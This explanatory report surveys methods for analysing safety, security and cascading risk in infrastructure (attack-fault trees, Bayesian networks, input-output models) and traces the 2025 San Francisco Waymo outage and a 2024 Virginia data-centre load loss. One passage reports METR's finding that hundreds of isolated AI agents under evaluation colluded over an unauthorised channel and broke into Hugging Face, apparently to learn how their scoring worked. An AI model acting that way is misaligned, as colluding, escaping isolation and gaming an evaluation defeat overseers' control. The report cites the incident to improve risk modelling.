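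Some measures reduce one kind of risk and increase the other. The standard example is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. Suppose the water company adds a second login to the override system so that attackers cannot send false commands. If the extra step raises the operator's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.25, the probability that the tank empties by accident rises from 0.000325 to 0.000375. A fault tree alone would show only this increase, because the lower risk of attack would appear in the attack tree.

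A survey by Kolb and colleagues found that existing methods handle such conflicts poorly. Half of the 14 methods combined fault trees and attack trees, but none added a symbol designed for interactions between safety and security, or a new metric for them. Only five could represent all four types of interaction that the survey considered, which include conflicts and cases where one countermeasure helps with both risks. The survey also found no large case studies, and the largest attack-fault tree in its comparison had 24 gates. Its literature search ended in 2020, so these findings don't cover the newer methods below.

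Attack-fault-defence trees, which Soltani and colleagues used in their satellite study, add countermeasures to the same diagram. In that study, one defence protects against an ordinary software bug and, together with a second defence, against an attack. A company with separate safety and security budgets might undervalue the first defence, because each department would see only part of its benefit. The study used no probabilities, so it shows which combinations lack a defence, but not which are likely.

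### Stating attacks as conditional results

In *Risk analysis of cyber-physical systems by GTST-MLD*, Di Maio says that safety and security analysts have traditionally worked separately because random failures differ from deliberate attacks. This difference is still a problem when an analyst puts both kinds of event in one tree and wants a single number from it.

An analyst who applies one rule for combining probabilities to the whole tree will get part of it wrong. For example, if an attacker can try only one of two alternatives, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the attacker's chance of success is 0.3, but the fault tree's OR formula gives 0.51.

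Researchers also disagree on whether attacks should have probabilities. Nai Fovino and colleagues calculate the probability that an attack achieves its goal as they would for a fault tree. Steiner and Liggesmeyer think a scale such as low, medium and high makes more sense for attacks, and propose a way to use it alongside probabilities for failures. Such a scale avoids false precision, but makes it hard to tell whether an attack rated medium matters more than a failure with a probability of 0.001.

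A better approach is to calculate the consequences of an attack without estimating how often attacks occur. Once the controller has accepted a manipulated schedule within its limits, only an override can keep the tank from emptying. As in the event tree, an override arrives in time with probability 0.796, so the tank empties with probability 0.204.

| Situation | Probability that the tank empties |
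|---|---|
| Ordinary peak-demand day, no attack | 0.000325 |
| Ordinary peak-demand day, manipulated schedule loaded | 0.204 |
| Heatwave day, manipulated schedule loaded | About 0.50 |
| Manipulated schedule loaded and link blocked all day | 1, unless somebody reaches the station in time |

The first figure includes the chance that something goes wrong, while the second assumes that it already has. The second is about 630 times the first, but because of this difference, that doesn't mean attacks cause 630 times as many dry taps. To work out how often an attempted attack would empty the tank, the analyst also needs the chance that the attempt succeeds in loading the schedule. If that chance were 0.3, the tank would empty in about 6% of attempts.

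The 0.204 estimate is also optimistic if it comes from drills that simulate accidental errors. An attacker can choose a schedule that looks normal, send it on a day when the operator is busy, or show the operator a false tank level. The company should use drills designed by someone trying to fool the operator.

A conditional result can still help with decisions. On ordinary peak-demand days, accidents empty the tank 0.0065 times a year. Attacks would match that if someone loaded a manipulated schedule on such a day once every 31 years. The company can't measure how often this would happen, but its managers can discuss whether it is likely to be more or less often than that, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

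*Parametric Analyses of Attack-Fault Trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) automates a similar idea. Its method finds the range of values for an attacker's time or budget for which an attack can succeed, instead of assuming one value.

### Generating the attack part automatically

The attack part of a combined tree goes out of date sooner than the rest, so it helps to regenerate that part automatically. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a set of tools that does this. Safety experts draw the fault tree by hand and mark the events that an attacker could cause. The tools then inspect the running system, look up published flaws in its software and attach the matching attack trees.

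They tested it on a laboratory drone controlled by 21 software modules. The tools searched about 272,000 entries in a database of flaws and identified 77 as relevant. Combining the results with three handmade fault trees produced trees of 38 to 1,845 nodes. A complete run took about 15 minutes, mostly because of the database search, so it is fast enough to repeat after every software update. The largest tree may include false matches because part of the search matched words in the flaws' descriptions.

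SAFT-GT assigns probabilities to attacks. It takes a public score that estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit a flaw, and converts it into a constant attack rate. The paper says the score covers the first 12 months after a flaw's publication, but its formula uses 30 days. For a score of 0.1, the average wait for an attack would be about nine and a half years using 12 months and about 285 days using 30 days. The choice of period could therefore determine whether attacks or accidents appear to be the greater risk.

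Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to combine the probabilities of attacks with those of accidental events. They recommend using the results only to compare versions of the same system, not to predict how often it will fail. That seems right, but even a comparison can mislead if one version has more attack events and the other more accidental ones, because an error in the attack rates would affect the two versions differently.

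Seven researchers discussed the tools at a workshop. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable, and the other six were neutral. The researchers had seen presentations of the tools but had not used them. One was sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks are never recorded. This is a particular problem for AI components, since a list of software flaws will probably not include a poisoned forecast or a misleading document.

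### When a safety response opens the next attack step

An event tree usually ends when the barriers have succeeded or failed. But a barrier can change the system in ways that help an attacker, so an outcome of the event tree may need to become a new entry in the attack tree.

*Safety Graph*, a paper from Colorado State University, demonstrates this on a simulated chemical plant. It models 32 faults, each with an event tree of five or six barriers, and uses planning software to search for a path from an attacker's foothold in the office network to the rupture of the reactor. The software found a path only when the model included the safety procedures as well as the attack steps and faults.

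The path included a sensible precaution in which operators are supposed to inspect the controller's program when a pressure sensor appears to fail. They do this from an engineering workstation that is normally offline, and connecting it also exposes it to the attacker. The researchers then replayed the path on a test network connected to the simulated plant.

Isolating the workstation closed the path. Skipping the inspection also closed it, but would be a poor remedy because the inspection is meant to find faults in the controller. A separate, isolated connection for the workstation keeps the benefit of the inspection without giving the attacker access.

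The study shows that a path exists but doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to follow it. It also fixes each barrier's outcome, whereas real operators may respond differently from one day to the next. If the software finds no path, this means only that the steps in the model don't connect; the model without safety procedures had also appeared safe.

A similar problem could arise at the pumping station. Suppose the company has protected the demand data and the message, so the easiest attack takes 70 units of effort. After an alarm, the company opens a remote connection so that the supplier can inspect the controller. If loading a schedule through that connection took an attacker 15 units, the easiest attack would take only 25 while the connection was open, including the 10 needed to avoid correction. An attacker who could cause a false alarm with 20 units of effort would not have to wait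 for a real one, and the total would be 45. The analyst should therefore recalculate the attack tree for the hours after an alarm, with the temporary connection included.

### Events that are neither accidents nor attacks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

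An attack tree that starts with a hostile person would leave this attack out, because no human intended it. A fault tree would include it only as a random failure, which is also wrong because the agents, unlike a broken relay, searched for a way past the safeguards.

Kolb and colleagues ask whether it matters if a disruption comes from a failure or an attack. They point out that analysts who merge the two cannot study conflicts between safety and security. The Hugging Face incident suggests that failures and attacks should also be kept apart because a search changes how barriers combine.

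In an invented example, three independent barriers each stop 90% of random errors, so a single error has a 0.001 probability of getting past all three. If 700 agents each made one independent attempt with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 50%. Agents that share what they learn could succeed more often, because each could use gaps that others had found. This is why an analyst can't multiply failure rates measured on random errors when the component is searching for a way past the barriers.

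One solution is to split the event in two. A company can treat the start of an unauthorised search like a failure and estimate its frequency from tests and logs. For everything that follows, the company can use the rules for attacks, assume the component will find the easiest path, and state the result as conditional on the search having started. The estimated frequency will still be uncertain, since the component may behave differently in a test than in normal use.

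The pump scheduler is far simpler than these agents and only produces schedules, so it could not break into another company. But it could still search in a limited way if its software submitted a new schedule each time the controller rejected one. Suppose it has underestimated demand, so every schedule it proposes is wrong, and each has an independent 0.1 chance of passing the limit check. With up to five attempts, the chance that one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. The probability that the tank empties on an ordinary peak-demand day would then nearly triple, from 0.000325 to about 0.00096, without an attacker or any new fault. The company could prevent this by having the controller follow its fixed rule for the rest of the day after the first rejection.

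## Feedback loops, timing and chains across sectors

The pumping station's dependency map contains a loop that none of its trees covers in full. If the district runs out of water, the data centre loses its cooling after about an hour and the scheduler stops. No schedule arrives at six the next morning, and if the fallback rule then fails, the tank runs dry again.

Part of this sequence resembles a real accident, the flood in Rome that Bloomfield and colleagues studied. Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) report in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* that the flood began in 2004 when a pipe supplying water to a telecommunications site's cooling plant broke. The water kept the backup generators from starting, and the equipment overheated while the cooling plant was off for repairs.

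A fault tree can't represent a loop. The analyst works back from the empty tank to "scheduler produces no schedule", then to "data centre loses cooling", then to "tank empties", where the tree started.

Ordinary trees also leave out partial losses, because each event either happens or doesn't, so a half-full tank counts as healthy. *Failure dependence and cascading failures* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that one component's failure may only make another work less well, which a tree with two states per component can't represent.

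### Unrolling the loop into time steps

The usual remedy is to draw the tree once for each time step, so that an event can cause only events in the same step or a later one. "Tank empties" then becomes two events, one on Monday and one on Tuesday:

- **Tank empties on Tuesday because of the loop** (AND)
  - No schedule on Tuesday because the data centre is off (AND)
    - Tank empties on Monday
    - Data centre has no other cooling
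  - Fallback rule fails on Tuesday

Each time step must be short enough that the loop cannot close within it. Here the loop does not close until the next morning's schedule, so one-day steps starting at 6 a.m. are short enough.

For a first estimate, suppose both days are ordinary peak-demand days, the tank is full again by Tuesday morning, and a data centre that lost its cooling on Monday is still off. When the taps run dry, the data centre loses cooling one time in five, so after a dry Monday the chance that the scheduler produces no schedule is about 0.2 instead of 0.002. The probability that the tank empties on Tuesday rises about sevenfold, from 0.000325 to about 0.0023. This figure takes into account that a scheduler that is off can't send a wrong schedule.

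The loop is still weak, because only 2 in 1,000 dry days (0.2 × 0.01) lead to another dry day through it. Without the fallback rule, 200 in 1,000 would.

Unrolling also exposes the assumption that the tank starts full, which was harmless in a tree for a single day. On a peak-demand day, the pumps have at most a tenth of their capacity to spare, or 2.4 hours of pumping. A tank that can supply the district for eight hours at that demand holds about seven hours of pumping, so refilling it would take roughly three such days. The tank would not be full on Tuesday, so the operator would have much less than eight hours to correct a mistake.

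The analyst can handle this by recording what carries over from one day to the next. With three tank levels and a data centre that is either on or off, the station can start the day in six conditions, and each needs its own set of probabilities. An analyst can manage six sets for one tank, but a whole town would need too many.

Removing the loop may be easier than modelling it. A data centre can use less water by switching from evaporative to dry cooling, but *Water-Energy-Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (2026) notes that this can raise its electricity demand in hot periods. The switch would remove an arrow from the district to the data centre but put more load on the grid during heatwaves, when a long outage is already more likely. Running a spare copy of the scheduler in another district would avoid that problem.

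### Dynamic fault trees, Bayesian networks and simulation

In a dynamic fault tree, a priority-AND gate produces its output only if its inputs fail in a given order. It can therefore distinguish a link failure before the operator's override from one after it. A spare gate represents a backup that stays on standby until the main component fails, and it can give the backup different failure rates on standby and in operation.

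Suppose, for example, that the generator fails to start 3% of the time and, once running, fails at a rate of 0.25% an hour. Its failure probability is then about 0.05 for an eight-hour power cut, as in the original tree, but 0.14 for a two-day one.

Accounting for the order of events makes the calculation much larger. The station's nine basic events can combine in 512 ways, or almost a million if order matters. The analyst also needs failure rates over time instead of one probability per day. Software can reduce the work, and *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) cites methods that convert dynamic fault trees into Bayesian networks and others that simulate them.

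A Bayesian network is a diagram of nodes and arrows in which each node has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Nodes can have more than two states, so the scheduler's output could be good, wrong or missing. One cause can also affect several nodes. For example, a heatwave can affect the scheduler, the grid and the operator.

Analysts can use the network for diagnosis as well as prediction. If no schedule arrives at six, the probability that the link is the cause is just over 70%, because the link fails more often than the scheduler. If the operator can still see the tank level reading, which is sent over the same link, the fault is almost certainly in the scheduler or the data centre.

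A Bayesian network can't contain a loop either, but a dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram for each time step, as the unrolled tree does. The probability tables grow quickly. A node with five causes, each with three states, needs a table with 243 rows, all of which someone must fill in. *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) argues that dynamic Bayesian networks tuned by experts are highly subjective and that the computation they require limits their use on large systems.

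A simulation steps through the station's operation hour by hour with random failures and tracks the water in the tank. Loops, delays and partial losses need no special treatment. For example, *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models power and communication networks in which a component can be working, failed or running at reduced capacity.

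Simulation is a slow way to study rare events. If the tank empties on one peak-demand day in 3,100, estimating that frequency to within about 10% requires simulating about 300,000 peak-demand days. Simulation also produces a record of each run instead of a short list of minimal cut sets, so a wrong assumption is harder to notice. A sensible compromise is to use the trees to find the important combinations and simulate only the part of the system with the tank and the loop.

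### Adding up risk along a chain

These methods need detailed knowledge of each component, which nobody has for all the infrastructure in a region. Kotzanikolaou, Theoharidou and Gritzalis developed a coarser method, dependency-chain risk, that treats a whole infrastructure or one of its main sites as a single node. Each link has a likelihood L that the failure passes along it and an impact I, from 1 to 9, on the node that receives it. The risk of a chain is the sum of the impacts, each multiplied by the likelihood of the failure getting that far:

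DR = L₁I₁ + L₁L₂I₂ + … + (L₁L₂…Lₙ)Iₙ

Stergiopoulos and colleagues apply the formula to California's electricity crisis, in which a substation failure disrupted gas production. The loss of gas reduced the steam available for extracting heavy oil.

| Link | Likelihood | Likelihood of getting this far | Impact | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation to gas production | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8 | 7.20 |
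| Gas production to steam units | 0.65 | 0.585 | 6 | 3.51 |
| Steam units to oil recovery | 0.70 | 0.41 | 6 | 2.46 |
| **Total** | | | | **13.17** |

The loss of oil made the power shortage worse, so this chain is also a loop. Following it back to the substation, with a likelihood of 0.15 and an impact of 3, would add only 0.18. The product of the likelihoods shrinks with each link, so the method can cut a loop off after a few links without losing much.

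The Critical Infrastructure Dependency Analysis (CIDA) tool lists every chain of up to five links and ranks the chains by risk. Users can include or exclude chains that revisit a node. CIDA can also estimate how each impact grows over time, using a ten-point time scale from 15 minutes to more than four weeks and a choice of slow, linear or rapid growth. For example, an impact of 8 that peaks after 24 hours would be about 3.5 after three hours with slow growth, 4.8 with linear growth and 5.5 with rapid growth. CIDA then adjusts these values with fuzzy logic, a way of calculating with loose categories such as "low" and "high".

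In the California example, the chain through gas production had the highest risk most of the time, but about 12 hours after the failure, a chain through fuel pipelines to airports and airlines overtook it. A regulator could use this information to decide where to send help first.

The numbers are weak because the team had no access to real risk assessments and chose the inputs for demonstration. Impact scores are also closer to rankings than to measurements, since nothing shows that an 8 is twice as bad as a 4. A total of 13.17 therefore has no unit and is useful only for comparing chains scored by the same people. The limit of five links comes from failure statistics based on media reports, in which cascades rarely reached nodes four or five links away, but journalists may have missed the more distant effects.

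Computing time is a smaller problem. With 1,000 nodes, CIDA took about 20 minutes when each node had one to three links and more than five and a half hours when each had four or five. The researchers estimate that an analysis over time would take ten times as long.

### Cascading and single-point risk in an AI metering system

*Risk impact pathway analysis (RIPA)* (Faraji, Mouratidis and Al Zakwani, 2026) applies a similar idea to a system that contains AI components. It studies LAMAD, a company in Oman whose software uses readings such as pressure and temperature to estimate how much oil, gas and water a well produces. The paper divides the system into 21 nodes and uses 33 dependencies for most of the analysis, although one passage gives 47.

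Each node first receives its own risk score, based mainly on published security flaws in its software. It then receives a share of the risk of every node it depends on. This share is the source's total risk multiplied by the weakness of each node (one minus its resilience), the strength of the link and the importance of the receiving node. For example, a source with a risk of 80% would add about four percentage points if both nodes had a resilience of 70%, the link a strength of 0.65 and the receiving node an importance of 0.9.

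| Node | Risk alone | Risk with cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 21 | 64.21% | 65.76% |
| AI flow meter | 79.68% | 91.79% |
| Metering analytics | 55.68% | 65.30% |
| AI engine | 44.73% | 44.94% |

The average barely moved, and only five nodes gained more than one percentage point. Accumulated risk could still affect priorities, as it moved the metering analytics from the moderate category to the high one. The AI engine gained almost nothing because only one other node feeds it. The score measures the risk a node receives, not the harm it can pass on, so the engine's low total doesn't mean a fault there would be harmless. The researchers rank whole paths separately to capture the harm passed on, and one of the three highest-ranked paths they report starts with the AI engine's predictions.

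They also report that choosing which nodes to protect by this method reduced total risk by 78% more than choosing by single-point risk. They compared the two in a simulation that made the same number of nodes more resilient by the same amount. The comparison is partly circular, because they measured the benefit with the same formula they used to choose the nodes by this method.

The exact figures are unreliable. The text gives the flow meter's increase as 15.20 percentage points, but the results table gives 12.11, and 15.2% appears to be the relative increase. More seriously, the total risk of the metering analytics is 65% in the main results, 81% in one sensitivity test and 96% in another, although all three are for the system's actual settings. Faraji and colleagues acknowledge that some inputs are expert judgements, that the tests are static and that the model leaves out human behaviour.

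### Partial losses that pass between sectors

The inoperability input-output model describes how much service each sector loses, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Haimes and Jiang introduced it in 2001 in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapting an economic model of how industries buy from one another. Its equation is:

q = Aq + c

Here q lists the total loss in each sector, c lists the direct loss from outside events such as a flood, and A contains the share of each sector's loss that passes to the others.

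Suppose a town's water sector directly loses 0.2 of its service. In this invented example, 0.5 of any water loss passes to the town's data centres and 0.3 of any data-centre loss passes back to water. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Round | Water loss | Data-centre loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.115 |
| 3 | 0.2345 | 0.117 |
| Final value | 0.235 | 0.118 |

Each trip round the loop adds 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, of the previous addition, so the losses settle. An ordinary tree cannot contain this loop, but the analyst can calculate the final losses directly as 0.2 / (1 − 0.15) = 0.235 for water and half that for the data centres.

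This simplicity depends on every effect being proportional, and Haimes and Jiang treat the linear model as a first approximation. In an example from Clavijo Mesa and colleagues, complete failure of one infrastructure causes a loss of 0.6 in another, and complete failure of the second causes a loss of 0.3 in the first. A direct loss of 0.8 becomes a total of 0.98. A direct loss of 0.9 would become 1.10, which is impossible because a sector can't lose more than all its service.

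Real systems also have thresholds. A tank fully covers a small shortage until it is empty, and data centres may all disconnect from the grid at once after a brief disturbance. The 2025 paper therefore lets the shares in A change with the size of the loss. Suppose the data centres could cover most small shortages from their own reserves, so that only 0.1 of any water loss below 0.25 passed to them. The totals would then be 0.206 for water and 0.021 for the data centres. To rely less on expert opinion, the paper estimates the shares by simulating the networks inside each sector, and demonstrates this on a power grid and a water network with five states each.

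A version with time steps moves each sector part of the way towards its new level at every step:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K(Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t))

K contains a rate for each sector, usually based on how long repairs take. A sector that needs 14 days to recover 99% of its lost service has a rate of 0.33 a day. Because K also multiplies the outside disturbance, a sector that is slow to repair is also slow to fail in the model. The model therefore misrepresents a power grid, which can fail in seconds and take days to restore, unless the analyst enters the initial loss directly.

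The data for A can come from official statistics. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (2005) uses publications of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, so the analyst does not need to conduct a long survey. But spending is a poor measure of dependence in an emergency. A data centre may spend very little on water and still stop without it. Stergiopoulos and colleagues also point out that such data describe only normal conditions.

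### Why coupled networks might collapse suddenly

Physicists have studied the more abstract question of how many random failures two linked networks can survive. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009 preprint; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks with random connections, in which each node depends on exactly one node in the other network. For example, a power station might depend on a computer that controls it, and the computer on the station's electricity.

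The model removes some nodes at random. Any node cut off from the main connected part of its network then fails too, and so does its partner in the other network. These failures cut off more nodes, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

If the average node has k connections, a single random network keeps a large working core as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the first failures. The coupled pair needs more than 2.4554/k. With an average of four connections per node, the single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, but the pair collapses after losing 39%.

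The collapse is also abrupt. A single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, while the coupled pair can drop from about 31% of its nodes working to almost none after a few more failures. Coupling also reverses earlier advice on network design. A few highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures, but in coupled networks a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it.

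Critics mostly accept the mathematics but doubt that infrastructure behaves this way. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) objects that real power and communication networks are not random. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) argues that a model must also include how electricity flows, because losing one line can overload another that shares no node with it.

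*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* makes the strongest case against the abstract approach. It finds that more coupling usually reduces risk in physical models, and that a power grid on its own is much more vulnerable than a simple contagion model suggests. Models based only on connections can therefore underestimate the danger inside the grid and overestimate the danger from its communication links.

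How far the result of Buldyrev et al. applies to a system depends largely on whether a node stops when its partner does. The pumping station keeps running, since its controller normally follows the fixed rule when the link fails. The result is better read as a warning about systems without such a fallback than as a forecast for any real town.

### Which methods researchers have used on AI components

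The RIPA study is the clearest application to AI, but it considers only malicious access and derives each node's initial risk from software flaws. An AI engine that has secure software but makes bad predictions would therefore receive a low risk score.

Dynamic fault trees have a similar gap. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) applies them to automated driving, where trained models often handle perception. The top layer of its trees shows how failed functions endanger the vehicle, the middle layer shows how faulty computing or wrong inputs make a function fail, and the bottom layer shows how the hardware fails. The analysis traces failures back to hardware and the communication lines between functions. It has no obvious place for a perception model that misses a pedestrian despite working hardware and a clear image.

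The published examples of dependency-chain risk, the inoperability model and coupled networks described above include no trained models. *Looking Forward* (2025), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, notes that researchers have studied cascades extensively in power grids and connected devices, but lists limiting them in AI systems as an open problem. Thapa and colleagues likewise leave cascades between sectors, and protective AI that makes them worse, to future research.

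To represent an AI component, these methods need to distinguish wrong outputs from missing ones. The inoperability model counts a scheduler as fully operational even if it sends a wrong schedule on time every day. The analyst could count wrong schedules as undelivered, but the model would then treat both failures as equally harmful, although the pumping station's fallback rule handles only missing schedules. Dependency-chain risk can distinguish the two if the analyst draws two links from the scheduler to the pumps, each with its own likelihood and impact. A Bayesian network can do this with one three-state node and can also include the tank level from one day to the next, which makes it the best fit for a station of this size.

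## Two recorded cascades traced through trees

The pumping station is an invented example, so it can't show whether these trees fit a real cascade. Two recent events are documented well enough to test this. In San Francisco in December 2025, a power cut affected driverless taxis, which then blocked streets. In Virginia in July 2024, the disturbance travelled the other way, from data centres back into the power grid.

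### San Francisco: a power cut and a queue

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer.

Most of the timing comes from Waymo (2026), a filing of 30 January 2026 that answered questions from the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark signals for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

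Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

Waymo cautions that not all the stops involved dark signals. Congestion, erratic driving by other people or stationary vehicles ahead may have caused some of them, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the number of long stops at dark signals.

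Waymo says in its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is more than four crossings for every long stop, so someone who watched a few crossings at random would probably have thought the cars were coping well.

### The city's account

City officials described more serious problems that evening. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the emergency management department said that dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, one wait lasted 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

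The mayor had trouble getting information too. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes a text he sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later, but the messages suggest that nobody told him straight away. The chief executive apologised for the "disconnect" at 8.24 p.m.

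The two sides also give different figures for how many cars people had to move. Waymo says it knows of two that first responders moved. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials put the number above 60.

These figures are compatible. Sixty-three is just under 4% of 1,593, which matches the share of stops that Waymo says ended in manual retrieval. The two cars would then be the ones that first responders moved, while Waymo's staff presumably collected the rest. It is unclear how many of the 63 blocked traffic. Waymo says some had parked out of the flow of traffic, and it declined to tell the hearing how long disabled cars had obstructed the streets. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 were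 in the area.

Accounts also differ on when the trouble began. Lightsource puts the first complaint to the city about a stalled Waymo at about 2.30 p.m., well before the surge in requests. If that car stopped before there was a backlog, it stopped for some other reason and needs a separate branch in the event tree, though one stalled car doesn't disprove Waymo's account.

### The event tree in words

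The initiating event is the loss of power to almost a third of the city. As in the pumping station's tree, each barrier matters only if the earlier ones have failed.

1. **Does the car cross the dark signal without asking?** If so, it drives on. If not, it waits for an answer.
2. **Does a remote worker answer promptly?** If so, the car makes a short stop. If not, it may block a lane.
3. **Has Waymo already taken its cars off the road?** If so, few cars are left to get stuck. On 20 December, the suspension came about 55 minutes after the surge began.
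4. **Can the emergency services reach Waymo about a car in their way?** If so, staff can try to move it remotely or send someone. If not, the first responders have to deal with it themselves.
5. **Can someone move the car quickly?** If so, the delay is short. If not, an ambulance or fire engine may have to wait or find another route.

For most cars, the event tree ended at one of the first two questions. The worst outcomes required all five barriers to fail, but these failures were not independent. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the first responder hotline. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that he gave up on customer support after about three minutes because other passengers' calls had overwhelmed it.

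The power cut also reached Waymo's buildings, which is why the company had begun calling cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. A map with a single arrow from the substation to the traffic signals would omit this effect.

### The node that a list of components would miss

Before the outage, an analyst could have written a failure table for this system with a row for each component. In that table, a signal without power goes dark, a car at a dark signal stops and asks a remote worker if it is unsure, the network delivers the question, and the worker answers it. Every row ends safely, and all of them would be correct on a day when only one signal was broken.

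The problem was the number of requests, which isn't a property of any of those components. In an invented example, the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. The queue stays short if 18 arrive each minute, but grows by five a minute if 25 arrive. After half an hour at that rate, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a person, even though the staff are working as fast as before and no car has misread a signal.

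The request queue therefore needs its own node between the cars and the staff. Its row in the table would read "more requests than staff can answer → late answers". The analyst needs to know how many requests the staff can handle and how many cars could ask at once. Response times from ordinary days are a poor guide to how many cars could ask at once, because a power cut makes many of them ask together.

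Delays in answering the queue can also add requests to it. A car waiting for an answer holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis, and some of those may then need help too.

### What Waymo's changes alter

Waymo has since changed several of these branches, most importantly the first. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and its director of product management told the hearing that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff at a dark signal. This keeps requests out of the queue, which is better than answering them faster.

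It also removes a human check that Waymo added as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. If a car misjudges a dark junction, nobody will correct it. The barrier works only if someone marks the right region in time, so the tree needs a new question about whether they did.

An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which should let Waymo act sooner than it did in December. The company also says it now keeps a line of communication open during large events and plans to update its training for first responders. These changes affect the hotline and the removal of stuck cars.

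The queue's capacity may not have changed. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car, or when it would increase its capacity. Another kind of emergency, such as an earthquake that left debris on many streets at once, could therefore still fill the queue. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

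Two later incidents had other causes, and neither tests the new rule for blackouts. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo says it tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 a.m. One car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere.

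### Virginia: six dips in 82 seconds

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. NERC's January 2025 *Incident Review* gives the second event's location only as the eastern grid, but PJM lists it among the events in the Virginia utility Dominion's part of its network.

The data centres' own protection systems disconnected them from the grid, and would have done so whatever their computers were running. No AI error was involved. NERC doesn't say how much of the computing in these buildings was for AI.

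At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Many short circuits are brief, so equipment at each end of a line automatically reconnects it after a moment. This fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit.

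The equipment at each end made three attempts, and the first attempts at the two ends coincided. Counting the original fault, this made six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted more than 66 milliseconds, but each lowered the nearby voltage to between 25 and 40% of normal.

Data centres have backup systems for such dips. In the most common designs, batteries take over at once and the building returns to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. In another design, a flywheel and a diesel engine take over, and someone usually has to switch the building back by hand.

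Some sites also had a control that counts dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until someone reconnects it (NERC, 2025).

The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the reconnection attempts and the counters interacted.

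When demand suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce too much electricity. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that was holding it up. NERC found no serious threat to the grid this time but warned that the risk could grow quickly as companies built more data centres.

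### A fault tree in which almost nothing is broken

The top event is that a data centre leaves the grid and stays off.

- **Data centre stays off the grid until someone reconnects it** (OR)
  - Dip counter reaches its limit (AND)
    - A nearby line has a permanent fault
    - Reconnection attempts bring the total to three dips within a minute
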